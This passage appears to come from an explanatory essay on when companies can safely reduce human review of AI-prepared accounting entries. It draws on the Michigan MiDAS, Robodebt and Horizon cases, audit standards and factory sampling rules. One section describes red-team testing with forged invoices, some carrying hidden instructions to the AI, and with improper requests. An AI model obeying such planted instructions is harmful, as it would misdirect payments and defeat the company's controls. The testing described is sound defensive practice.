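Elish's cases show organisations and the public blaming the wrong person. The best reply is that this doesn't justify making nobody answerable. If the people who designed, bought, configured and used a system all share responsibility, each can blame the others. Choosing someone in advance prevents this and can also encourage checks before an error occurs. Paqvalén said that if AI produces a wrong number, "it's still my name on the financial statements". A finance chief who thinks this way has a personal reason to refuse to switch the system on without seeing test results.

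British regulators require banks to make named senior managers responsible for important functions. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that the supplier running the system was ready, not for failing to check transactions.

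The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could name an individual, rather than a committee or department, who is accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. The question is useful, but when one agent's output becomes the next one's input, naming a different person for each agent could lead them to blame one another again. Naming one person for the whole process, from invoice to payment, would be better. That person also needs the authority to stop the process and a budget to test it, or they will be in a moral crumple zone too.

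### Insurance

Insurance could take over one part of accountability, which is paying for losses. It might also deter some carelessness, because insurers have a reason to measure errors and charge careless companies more.

Suppose the imaginary company wants to insure its 120 very large entries a year, and an error on any of them costs $5 million. If the AI gets one in 10,000 wrong, the expected claims are 120 × 0.0001 × $5 million, or $60,000 a year. If the insurer expects to pay out 60 percent of its premiums and needs the rest for costs and profit, it will charge $100,000. If it believes the error rate could be one in 1,000, it will charge $1 million. A company whose AI has the lower error rate but can't prove it would therefore pay an extra $900,000 a year.

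The insurer would probably want a person to keep reviewing these entries. With the reviewer from the earlier worked case, expected claims would fall to about $30,000 and the premium to $50,000. The company would spend $24,000 on review to save $50,000 on insurance. For $500 errors on routine entries, the company would probably buy no insurance and absorb the losses. Insurance therefore puts a price on going without review, but it doesn't settle whether to review.

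While a single company would need centuries to learn the error rate on its largest entries, an insurer with 1,000 such customers sees 120,000 of these entries a year and can learn it much sooner. But one flaw in a shared model could affect all 1,000 customers at once. The insurer can plan for ten separate $5 million failures a year, which cost $50 million, but not for 1,000 in the same week, which would cost $5 billion.

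This may be partly why insurers are cautious. According to American Banker, standard policy wording that took effect in January 2026 lets them exclude generative AI from commercial general liability cover. The article also cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, though it doesn't give the low starting number. The exclusion matters less for bookkeeping, because general liability policies mostly cover injuries and damaged property. For accounting errors, a company's professional liability, crime and cyber policies are more relevant, and their wording may differ.

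Software vendors are unlikely to cover the loss. American Banker says their contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. A company that pays $60,000 a year for its accounting agent could then recover at most $60,000 of a $5 million loss.

Insurance also pays only once somebody has established that an error happened. For the victims of three public scandals, that took years.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

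The three scandals, which involved an American benefits agency, the Australian government and the British Post Office, show how much harm a wrong financial finding can do when the person it concerns can't get anyone to correct it. They don't refute the argument that a good track record makes review unnecessary, because none of the systems had a proven record of being more accurate than people.

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) is the unemployment system whose unread questionnaires led to accusations of fraud. It began deciding fraud cases in October 2013 and also searched old claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* says the affected claims went back as far as 2007, so some people had to answer for benefits they had received six years earlier. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless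 claimants falsely accused* reports that the fines were also automatic.

The well-known 93 percent error rate comes from a partial check. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state had re-examined only some of the 53,633 cases the system flagged. A union newspaper article, Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017), reports that a full review in 2017 covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and reversed 85 percent of the accusations. The 85 percent probably applies only to cases that the software decided alone, since the error rate was much lower where a person had taken part. Either way, the agency could have discovered the problem in an afternoon by checking ten findings at random, because at an 85 percent error rate it would have expected eight or nine of them to be wrong.

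Correction took so long partly because the agency hadn't properly told people about the accusations. The state auditor found in 2014 that notice was inadequate, so people couldn't appeal in time, as Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports. Those who did appeal learned that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support the findings, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). By then some people had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

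The victims sued in 2015, but the state disputed that it owed them damages until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 2022, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, but it covered only people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015. Lawyers listed about 8,100 of them, compared with about 40,000 people accused, according to the AI Incident Database. The settlement averages less than $2,500 for each person listed, before legal fees. Michigan was able to pay throughout, but that alone did very little for most of the victims.

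### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme started in 2015 and looked for welfare recipients who had underreported their earnings. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. This method assumed that people on benefits had stable earnings all year, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains.

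Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and receives benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging her pay over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so under the scheme she appears to have hidden A$13,000 and must repay part of her benefits. The software did this arithmetic correctly, so comparing its output with the averaging formula would not have revealed the error in the formula.

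*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 report by an Australian Senate committee, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a later statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The official inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

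IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. That is right, but having an official approve each debt would have changed nothing if the official applied the same formula. The harm came from removing the earlier step in which staff could ask employers what a person had earned in each fortnight.

Some people appealed their debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says numerous first-level tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme continued until 2019. The tribunal didn't publish those decisions. Each successful appeal cancelled one debt, and the next person had to start again. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level rulings that affect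 social security policy and letting independent experts examine the algorithms. It also said the agency should generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. A company could similarly treat a successful complaint as a test result for the whole system, rather than only refunding the person who complained.

The corruption findings took even longer. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission, or NACC (2026), reported that two of the six people the inquiry had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) says that one of them intentionally misled another department in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for the cabinet. But Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* reports that there was not enough evidence that prosecutors could use in court. Identifying who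 was responsible therefore does not guarantee punishment.

Victims are still waiting for part of their compensation. The Federal Court approved A$475 million on 23 June 2026, on top of about A$112 million paid in 2022. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the first individually assessed payments should arrive in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

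### Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches. They counted their cash and compared it with Horizon's balance, and if the cash fell short, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from them. Bugs could make Horizon show a shortfall when no cash was missing. In 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen froze, the subpostmaster pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

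Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office brought about 700 of those prosecutions. Many other subpostmasters paid the shortfalls from their savings. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

Nobody has established Horizon's error rate, and most of its balances were probably correct. At a trial in 2019, the Post Office's expert argued that bugs were unlikely to explain the claimants' losses because there were so many branch accounts, but the judge rejected the calculation. Even if the figures had been sound, a low average error rate would not have shown that the accused were guilty. Suppose Horizon showed a false shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000, and subpostmasters stole in another one in 10,000. Then 99.99 percent of monthly accounts would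 be free of false shortfalls, yet half of the subpostmasters with a shortfall would be innocent. A good track record can therefore justify trusting a system's routine output without settling a dispute about one particular result.

Horizon also had many people in the loop. Auditors visited branches, investigators questioned subpostmasters, and prosecutors and judges examined the cases, but many of them assumed Horizon's balance was correct. The subpostmasters were a clear case of a moral crumple zone. They had to sign accounts they couldn't investigate. To keep their branches open, some signed off balances they knew were wrong, and were then prosecuted for false accounting.

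The Post Office controlled the evidence. It denied for years that Fujitsu could change branch records remotely, and its helpline told some callers that nobody else had their problem. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Subpostmasters could hardly provide that evidence without access to Fujitsu's error logs. In December 2019, after 555 people sued, the High Court found that bugs could have caused shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by law in 2024, 25 years after the software arrived.

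### Returns that taxpayers can correct

Pre-filled tax returns show that a government can use unreviewed figures about millions of people without this kind of harm. In Norway, the tax authority fills in each person's return with figures from employers, banks and other sources, and makes it available to them in the spring. Taxpayers can correct any errors. If they do nothing by the deadline, the return counts as filed, so it can become final without anyone having checked it.

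Robodebt also let people correct their income online, so a right to make corrections isn't enough. A Norwegian taxpayer sees last year's salary and can compare it with a recent payslip. Robodebt asked people for payslips that were sometimes years old, and its letters didn't make clear that the figures were averages. If a Norwegian taxpayer doesn't respond, the figure the employer reported stands, whereas people who didn't respond to Robodebt could end up with a debt based on an assumption.

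Reviewing less is safer when errors are easy to correct, and the break-even rule can show by how much. Suppose an error on a tax return costs $2,000 if uncorrected, and taxpayers correct 80 percent of errors at a cost of $50 each in time and trouble. The average loss from an error that no reviewer catches falls from $2,000 to $440 (0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $2,000). For the reviewer in the routine case, the error rate above which review is worth its cost rises from about 0.5 percent to about 1.1 percent.

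The 80 percent is realistic only for errors that hurt the taxpayer. Someone whose pre-filled return leaves out $5,000 of income has much less reason to mention it, and a supplier that the forklift's owner has paid twice may also keep quiet. The tax office and the company still have to look for those errors, and a random sample would be enough for that.

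## How review could be reduced in stages

A company can stop reviewing its AI system's work one kind of task at a time, and restore review if results get worse. Auditors and factories already have written rules for checking less after good results.

### Relying on an earlier test

Suppose the imaginary company's payment software blocks any bill that lacks a purchase order. An American auditor who tests this control one year may not have to repeat the test the next. Paragraphs B28 to B33 of the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing internal controls, call this benchmarking and allow it only for fully automated controls. The auditor must verify that the control hasn't changed since the last test and keep testing the company's controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations. The auditor must also repeat the original test eventually. AS 2201 sets no interval,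 but Protiviti (2022), a consulting firm, describes three years as generally appropriate and says that benchmarking typically doesn't suit high-risk areas such as revenue.

Benchmarking works because a fixed rule applies the same test to every bill. An auditor can submit one bill with a purchase order and one without, and learn almost everything about the control. A language model that assigns bills to accounts can't be tested with so few cases, because it may code a forklift repair correctly and a pump repair incorrectly. Many models' output is also partly random, so the same repair could get a different code tomorrow.

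Updates are a bigger obstacle. Under AS 2201, benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software whose code the customer can't modify, because the program will probably stay the same. Customers can't modify an AI service either, but the vendor can replace the model behind it overnight, possibly without notice. A company can reduce this problem by contracting for a fixed version or running a model on its own computers. Even with a fixed model, the bills may change. AS 2201 gives the example of a control that is designed for files with only positive amounts and stops working once credits appear.

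Benchmarking therefore suits the fixed limits around an AI system better than the system itself. An auditor could benchmark a rule that stops the AI from posting bills above $1,000, but would have to keep testing how the AI codes bills below that limit. Under paragraph B9, auditors can't conclude that a control works just because they found no misstatements, although finding none can affect how much they test.

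### How factories earn lighter inspection

Factory inspection is a closer precedent because it allows for output that varies. A buyer checks a random sample from each batch of parts and accepts the batch if the sample contains few enough defects. The international standard for this, ISO 2859-1, defines normal, reduced and tightened inspection. Reduced inspection usually means smaller samples than normal, and tightened inspection makes a batch harder to pass. The table combines the switching rules in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* with the extra conditions in Instron's *Acceptance Sampling*.

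| Current level | Next level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Reduced | A switching score of at least 30, steady production and approval by the responsible authority |
| Reduced | Normal | One batch fails, production becomes irregular or other conditions warrant it |
| Normal | Tightened | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Tightened | Discontinued | Five batches fail during tightened inspection |

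"Discontinued" means that the buyer stops using samples to accept batches until the supplier fixes the problem, not that the buyer trusts the supplier.

Under the simplest sampling plans, which allow at most one defect in the sample, each accepted batch adds two points to a supplier's switching score, and a failure resets the score to zero. A supplier therefore needs 15 accepted batches in a row to qualify for reduced inspection, and loses it after a single failure. The older American rules in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* required ten in a row.

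The latest edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds an even lighter level, at which inspectors skip some randomly chosen batches. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, points out that the "supplier" in the switching rules can be a department that passes its products to another part of the same company. The previous edition, ISO (1999), listed data, records and administrative procedures among the things people could inspect this way. A finance department could therefore treat a week of AI-prepared entries as a batch.

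Two features of the standard are worth copying. The responsible authority, rather than the supplier, decides whether to reduce inspection. The standard also applies separately to each production process, and an updated AI model is arguably a new process that should start again at normal inspection. But factory sampling mostly counts defective items, while a finance department also has to consider how large each error is and whether someone is trying to fool the inspector.

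### Choosing the work and the tolerable loss

The company should start with a narrow category. Suppose 20,000 of its 50,000 monthly entries are supplier bills below $1,000 that match a purchase order and come from suppliers it has paid before. The company uses the amount on the purchase order, not the AI's reading of the bill, to decide which bills are below $1,000.

Before any test, managers decide how much loss they could accept. If an error costs $500 on average, a limit of $50,000 a month would allow 100 errors. This is an error rate of 0.5 percent, half the break-even rate for routine entries. The limit is too high if errors of $600,000 a year, all in the same direction, would make the accounts materially wrong.

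The FRC, Britain's audit regulator, gives audit firms similar advice about defining the task. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) advises firms to test a tool in a particular use, because a tool that works well for one task may fail at another. If a firm defines the use more broadly, it needs fewer tests, but each test takes more work to give the same assurance.

### Shadow running and blind grading

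For three months, including the end of a quarter, the AI processes these bills without affecting the ledger while clerks do the work as usual. The company picks 3,000 of the 60,000 bills at random, from as many suppliers as possible, and gets three versions of each entry. The AI prepares one, a clerk prepares another, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the bill before corrects or approves a copy of the AI's version.

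Accountants from outside the company then grade all three versions without knowing which is which. Every version should have the same format, since a polished explanation would reveal which one came from the AI. The graders need the original documents and permission to call the warehouse, or they will miss errors that the paperwork doesn't show. At $10 per bill, the grading costs $30,000.

Suppose they find the following:

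| Process | Errors in 3,000 entries |
|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 30 |
| AI alone | 3 |
| AI with a reviewer | 7 |

The reviewer corrected two of the AI's three errors but made six correct entries wrong. That difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that review does harm, but the test gives much stronger evidence that review isn't worth its cost. With two useful corrections in 3,000 reviews, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of reviews that help is 0.21 percent. A $2 review that guards against a $500 loss would have to help at least 0.4 percent of the time to pay for itself. Reviewers who know they are in a test probably also look harder than usual, which makes review seem more useful than it is.

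With three errors, the upper bound on the AI's error rate is 0.26 percent, well below the 0.5 percent limit. If the AI had made 12 errors, its measured rate of 0.4 percent would still be under the limit, but the upper bound would be about 0.65 percent. The company would then have to test more bills or keep the reviewers.

### Planted errors and forged documents

Three thousand ordinary bills may not include any forgeries, so the company has to make some to test the AI. Someone outside accounts payable prepares invoices with altered bank details, duplicates with new invoice numbers, and documents with hidden instructions to the AI. The same person also asks the AI to do improper things, such as recording a repair as equipment. Blocks in the payment system prevent these tests from having any real effect.

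The company should score each kind of attack separately. If the AI and the controls around it stop all 60 forgeries of one kind, the upper bound on that kind's success rate is 5 percent, but that result doesn't apply to other kinds. If even one forgery gets paid, the company should delay the release until someone fixes the gap, however good the accuracy figures are.

Ordinary tests also need difficult cases. The FRC suggests testing unusual cases, a wide variety of cases and cases that target known weaknesses such as overconfidence. Variety matters because people can't easily predict where an opaque tool will perform badly. For accounts payable, test cases could include handwritten invoices, credit notes and invoices from a supplier that has just changed its billing schedule.

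### Releasing the small bills first

The company now lets the AI post 2,000 of the 20,000 bills without review for a month, and will let it post all of them if nothing goes wrong. The FRC describes a similar limited release at audit firms, where a few teams try a new tool and often still carry out the usual procedures in full.

The company should reduce review first where errors are easy to reverse. An accountant can correct a wrong expense code later, but may never recover money sent to a fraudster. To make mistaken payments easier to stop, the company can hold each payment for five days after the AI posts the bill and require a person to confirm any change to a supplier's bank details by phone.

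Reviewing all 20,000 bills at two minutes each would take about 670 hours a month, the work of four people, and cost $40,000. Instead, the company checks a random 500 of them each month. At ten minutes and $10 each, these checks take half of one person's time and cost $5,000, so the company saves $35,000 a month on review. If the AI gets one bill in a thousand wrong, about 20 errors a month remain, and they cost $10,000.

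Each of the company's other routine categories needs its own test before release from review. A reviewer continues to check the ten very large entries, because the company could never collect enough of them to show that the AI is accurate enough.

### What 500 random checks can find

A random sample of 500 bills will usually reveal a serious decline in accuracy, but it can't measure a very low error rate well. If the AI gets 1 percent of the bills wrong, the sample has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one error. If it gets 0.1 percent wrong, the chance is only 39 percent, so a month with no errors in the sample is weak evidence that the error rate is below 0.1 percent.

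Twelve months without an error would provide 6,000 checked bills and an upper bound of 0.05 percent on the error rate, but only if the system stayed the same all year. A system that errs once in a thousand bills would make about six errors in 6,000, so it would almost never have an error-free year. The company shouldn't require one, because six errors would still put the upper bound at about 0.2 percent, well within the limit.

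For the same reason, restoring full review after a single error would be a mistake. The table shows how often different triggers would restore full review.

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 500 | Chance of at least three errors in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39% | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 92% | 46% |
| 1% | 99% | 88% |

With a trigger of three errors, a system with an error rate of 0.1 percent would cause a false alarm about once every six years. If the rate rose to 1 percent, the company would find out within two months about 98 percent of the time. At 0.5 percent, the highest rate managers can accept, the trigger would go off in nearly half of all months, which seems about right.

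After a good year, the company could cut the sample to 200, much as a factory moves to reduced inspection. This would save another $3,000 a month, and if the error rate were 1 percent, the company would still have an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one error. The smaller sample would need a new trigger. Cutting the sample to zero would save only $2,000 more a month and leave the company with no way to notice a decline in the AI's accuracy.

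### When review has to come back

The company writes down in advance which events will restore full review: three errors in a monthly sample, one forged bill that gets paid, a change in the tax rules for these bills, or any change to the model or its instructions. Reviewers then check every bill in the category until someone finds the cause. Following the factory rule, the company could require five good weekly samples before it reduces review again.

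After a model change, the company can run the 3,000 graded bills through the new version, examine the answers that differ, and test it on new forgeries instead of repeating the whole programme. It should also grade some recent bills, because the vendor may have used the old ones to train the new model.

Some products change so often that a company that restored review after every change would never stop reviewing. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026), whose author works with the invoice-software company PredictAP, reports that PredictAP retrains its models daily on customers' corrections. This stops the software from repeating errors that accountants have corrected, but the article warns that a system that learns too quickly can also pick up a reviewer's mistake. A customer could ask the vendor to collect the corrections and release them once a month, after a test.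 If the vendor refuses, the customer could run a fixed set of graded bills through the software every morning and hold the day's postings if the results get worse.

Restoring review also takes people. If the company has moved its four reviewers to other work, it won't have 670 hours of review time available next week. It needs a way to slow down, such as returning to the previous version of the software or delaying payments that aren't yet due. An audit of the programme should include a drill to test whether staff can carry out the plan to restore review.

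### Escalation by the AI's confidence

The company can keep some review at a much lower cost by having people check only the entries with low confidence scores. PredictAP's software, for instance, scores its confidence in the supplier, the property and the ledger account separately, and sends an invoice to a person when confidence is low. If the scores are reliable, most of the errors will be in the small group of entries that people check.

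Suppose the AI makes 20 errors in the 20,000 bills, and 12 of them are among the 1,000 bills it marks as low confidence. The error rate in that group is 1.2 percent, slightly above the break-even rate, so reviewing those bills is just worth the cost. The other 19,000 bills contain 8 errors, a rate of about 0.04 percent, so reviewing them would cost more than it saves.

The company tests the confidence scores by grouping graded bills by score and comparing each group's score with the share of bills the AI got right. Among 1,000 bills scored at 99 percent, about ten should be wrong. If graders find 30 errors, the system is overconfident. The vendor can correct this by fitting a curve to the graded results, so that bills previously scored at 99 percent receive 97 percent instead. Very high scores need large samples to test, because even 1,000 bills scored at 99.9 percent should contain only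 about one error.

Scores that are right on average can still be wrong for a particular kind of bill. If one of the ten errors is among 900 domestic bills and the other nine are among 100 foreign ones, the AI is 99 percent accurate overall, as stated, but only 91 percent accurate on the foreign bills. The Northeastern article explains that a score of 90 percent means nine out of ten "comparable" predictions are right, and that nobody can say exactly which invoices are comparable.

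Even well-calibrated scores miss the eight errors in the example that the AI made with high confidence. An AI that learned from years of wrongly coded repairs will repeat the mistake and give it a high score. It will also give high scores to a good forgery and to an invoice for a repair that later failed, because nothing in the document looks wrong. Raising the threshold sends more bills to reviewers but still misses errors in the bills with the highest scores, so the random checks have to include those bills.

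The FRC's guidance describes an imaginary audit firm that relies on escalation in this way. Its AI tool reads a client's contracts and selects those most likely to contain revenue errors, which auditors then test. The tool refers uncertain cases to a person, and the firm tests this by giving it deliberately ambiguous ones. Nobody reviews the tool's decision on each contract, so the firm has to rely on the tool's test results. Auditors also watch for signs that the tool is misclassifying contracts. A random check of contracts it did not select would be a stronger safeguard.

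### What firms and regulators measure now

Few organisations seem to do much to measure this. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the FRC, the audit regulator, examined how the six largest British audit firms tested and monitored their automated tools. It found "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact". The firms mostly counted how many audit teams used the popular tools, typically to manage software licences. All six tested tools before release, but they generally relied on the person in charge of a tool to notice when a change meant it needed retesting. Only one required retesting at least every three years.

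The review covered automated tools in general, many of them ordinary data analysis, though Raconteur, a business magazine, reported the finding as one about AI. At the time, the firms' generative AI was limited to aids such as chatbots. The 2024 evidence shows that large firms used audit technology for years without measuring whether audits got better, but it doesn't show how they monitor AI today.

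The FRC became more specific in its March 2026 guidance, which the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls the first from any audit regulator in the world. The FRC accepts that less review may be appropriate when a tool consistently does well in testing and staff know how to use it. It suggests monitoring the tool's output and patterns of failure, and retesting it after significant updates or when problems appear. But it sets no sample size or maximum error rate, and leaves the amount of review to professional judgment.

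One of its examples shows how cautious that judgment may be. An imaginary firm uses AI to summarise a client's board minutes and considers letting auditors rely on the summary alone. It decides that current models may not be consistent enough, so auditors still have to read the minutes. The tool can help them focus on the important parts, but it saves less time than a summary they could rely on alone.

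The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, published in July 2026, reports that some firms now use generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, though inspectors saw little of it in the audits they examined. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms govern, control and monitor it, which should provide newer evidence. In the latest inspections, 79 percent of 116 audits needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before. These results can't provide that evidence in the meantime because they don't separate audits that used AI from those that didn't.

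Clare Walsh of the Institute of Analytics told Raconteur it was unclear whether companies could ever prove that an AI audit tool detects everything regulators expect. Companies probably can't, but nobody can prove that about a team of auditors either. A firm could plant misstatements in copies of old audit files and compare how many its teams find with and without the tool. This would measure the tool's effect on audit quality, which the FRC found nobody was measuring.

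### Cost, incentives and lost expertise

The programme is too expensive for small categories. Testing the 20,000 bills costs $30,000 and pays for itself in less than a month. But if a category has only 1,000 bills a month, reviewing them all costs $2,000, while checking 500 at random would cost $5,000. A test of 600 bills, with 100 random checks a month afterwards, would cost $6,000 and save $1,000 a month, so it would take six months to break even. The category would pass the test only if the graders found no errors, and a model update might make the result out of date before the six months were over. The company should keep reviewing all the bills in such categories.

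If a small company has no category large enough to test reliably, it could rely partly on tests that an independent assessor carried out for many of the vendor's customers. Auditors already do something similar when an outside business processes a company's transactions. AS 2201 lets them use a report from that business's auditor if it includes tests of whether the controls worked. If a significant period has passed since those tests, they must ask what has changed. The small company would still need to check some of its own bills, because its suppliers and accounts may differ from those in the assessor's tests.

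Incentives are harder to fix. The controller who would save $35,000 a month and the vendor both want the AI to pass, while reviewers who might lose their jobs want it to fail. Once review is reduced, the savings appear every month but the losses may take years to discover, so managers will be tempted to explain away a bad sample or raise the limit.

The company can reduce this pressure by separating the roles. Internal audit draws the samples, outsiders grade them, and the audit committee sets the limits, much as the responsible authority does in factory inspection. The software should also restore review automatically when a trigger goes off, so that anyone who wants to override it has to ask the committee and give a reason. None of this helps if the committee doesn't care about the results, but it does make clear who decided to ignore them.

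Loss of expertise is the hardest objection to answer. Phil Broadbery, head of technology at the audit firm PKF Littlejohn, asked in Raconteur how the industry can train new auditors if AI takes over basic work such as collecting evidence. He called cutting junior jobs for this reason "a very short-term decision" whose effects would appear in five to ten years. Raconteur reports that KPMG reduced its graduate intake by about a third, from 1,399 in 2023 to 942 in 2025. It links the cut to AI but gives no evidence that AI caused it. The FRC expects technology to change the skills auditors need and how firms train them.

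The random checks can provide some training. A junior accountant could code each of the 500 bills from the original documents before seeing the AI's answer, and a senior could go through the differences. This teaches more than approving the AI's suggestions, but it is only half of one full-time job, whereas reviewing all the bills employed four people. The company could also have people process one category by hand for a week each quarter. Keeping one extra accountant for this work at $60 an hour would reduce the monthly saving from $35,000 to about $25,000, but the company would have someone who still knew how to do the work when a trigger went off.
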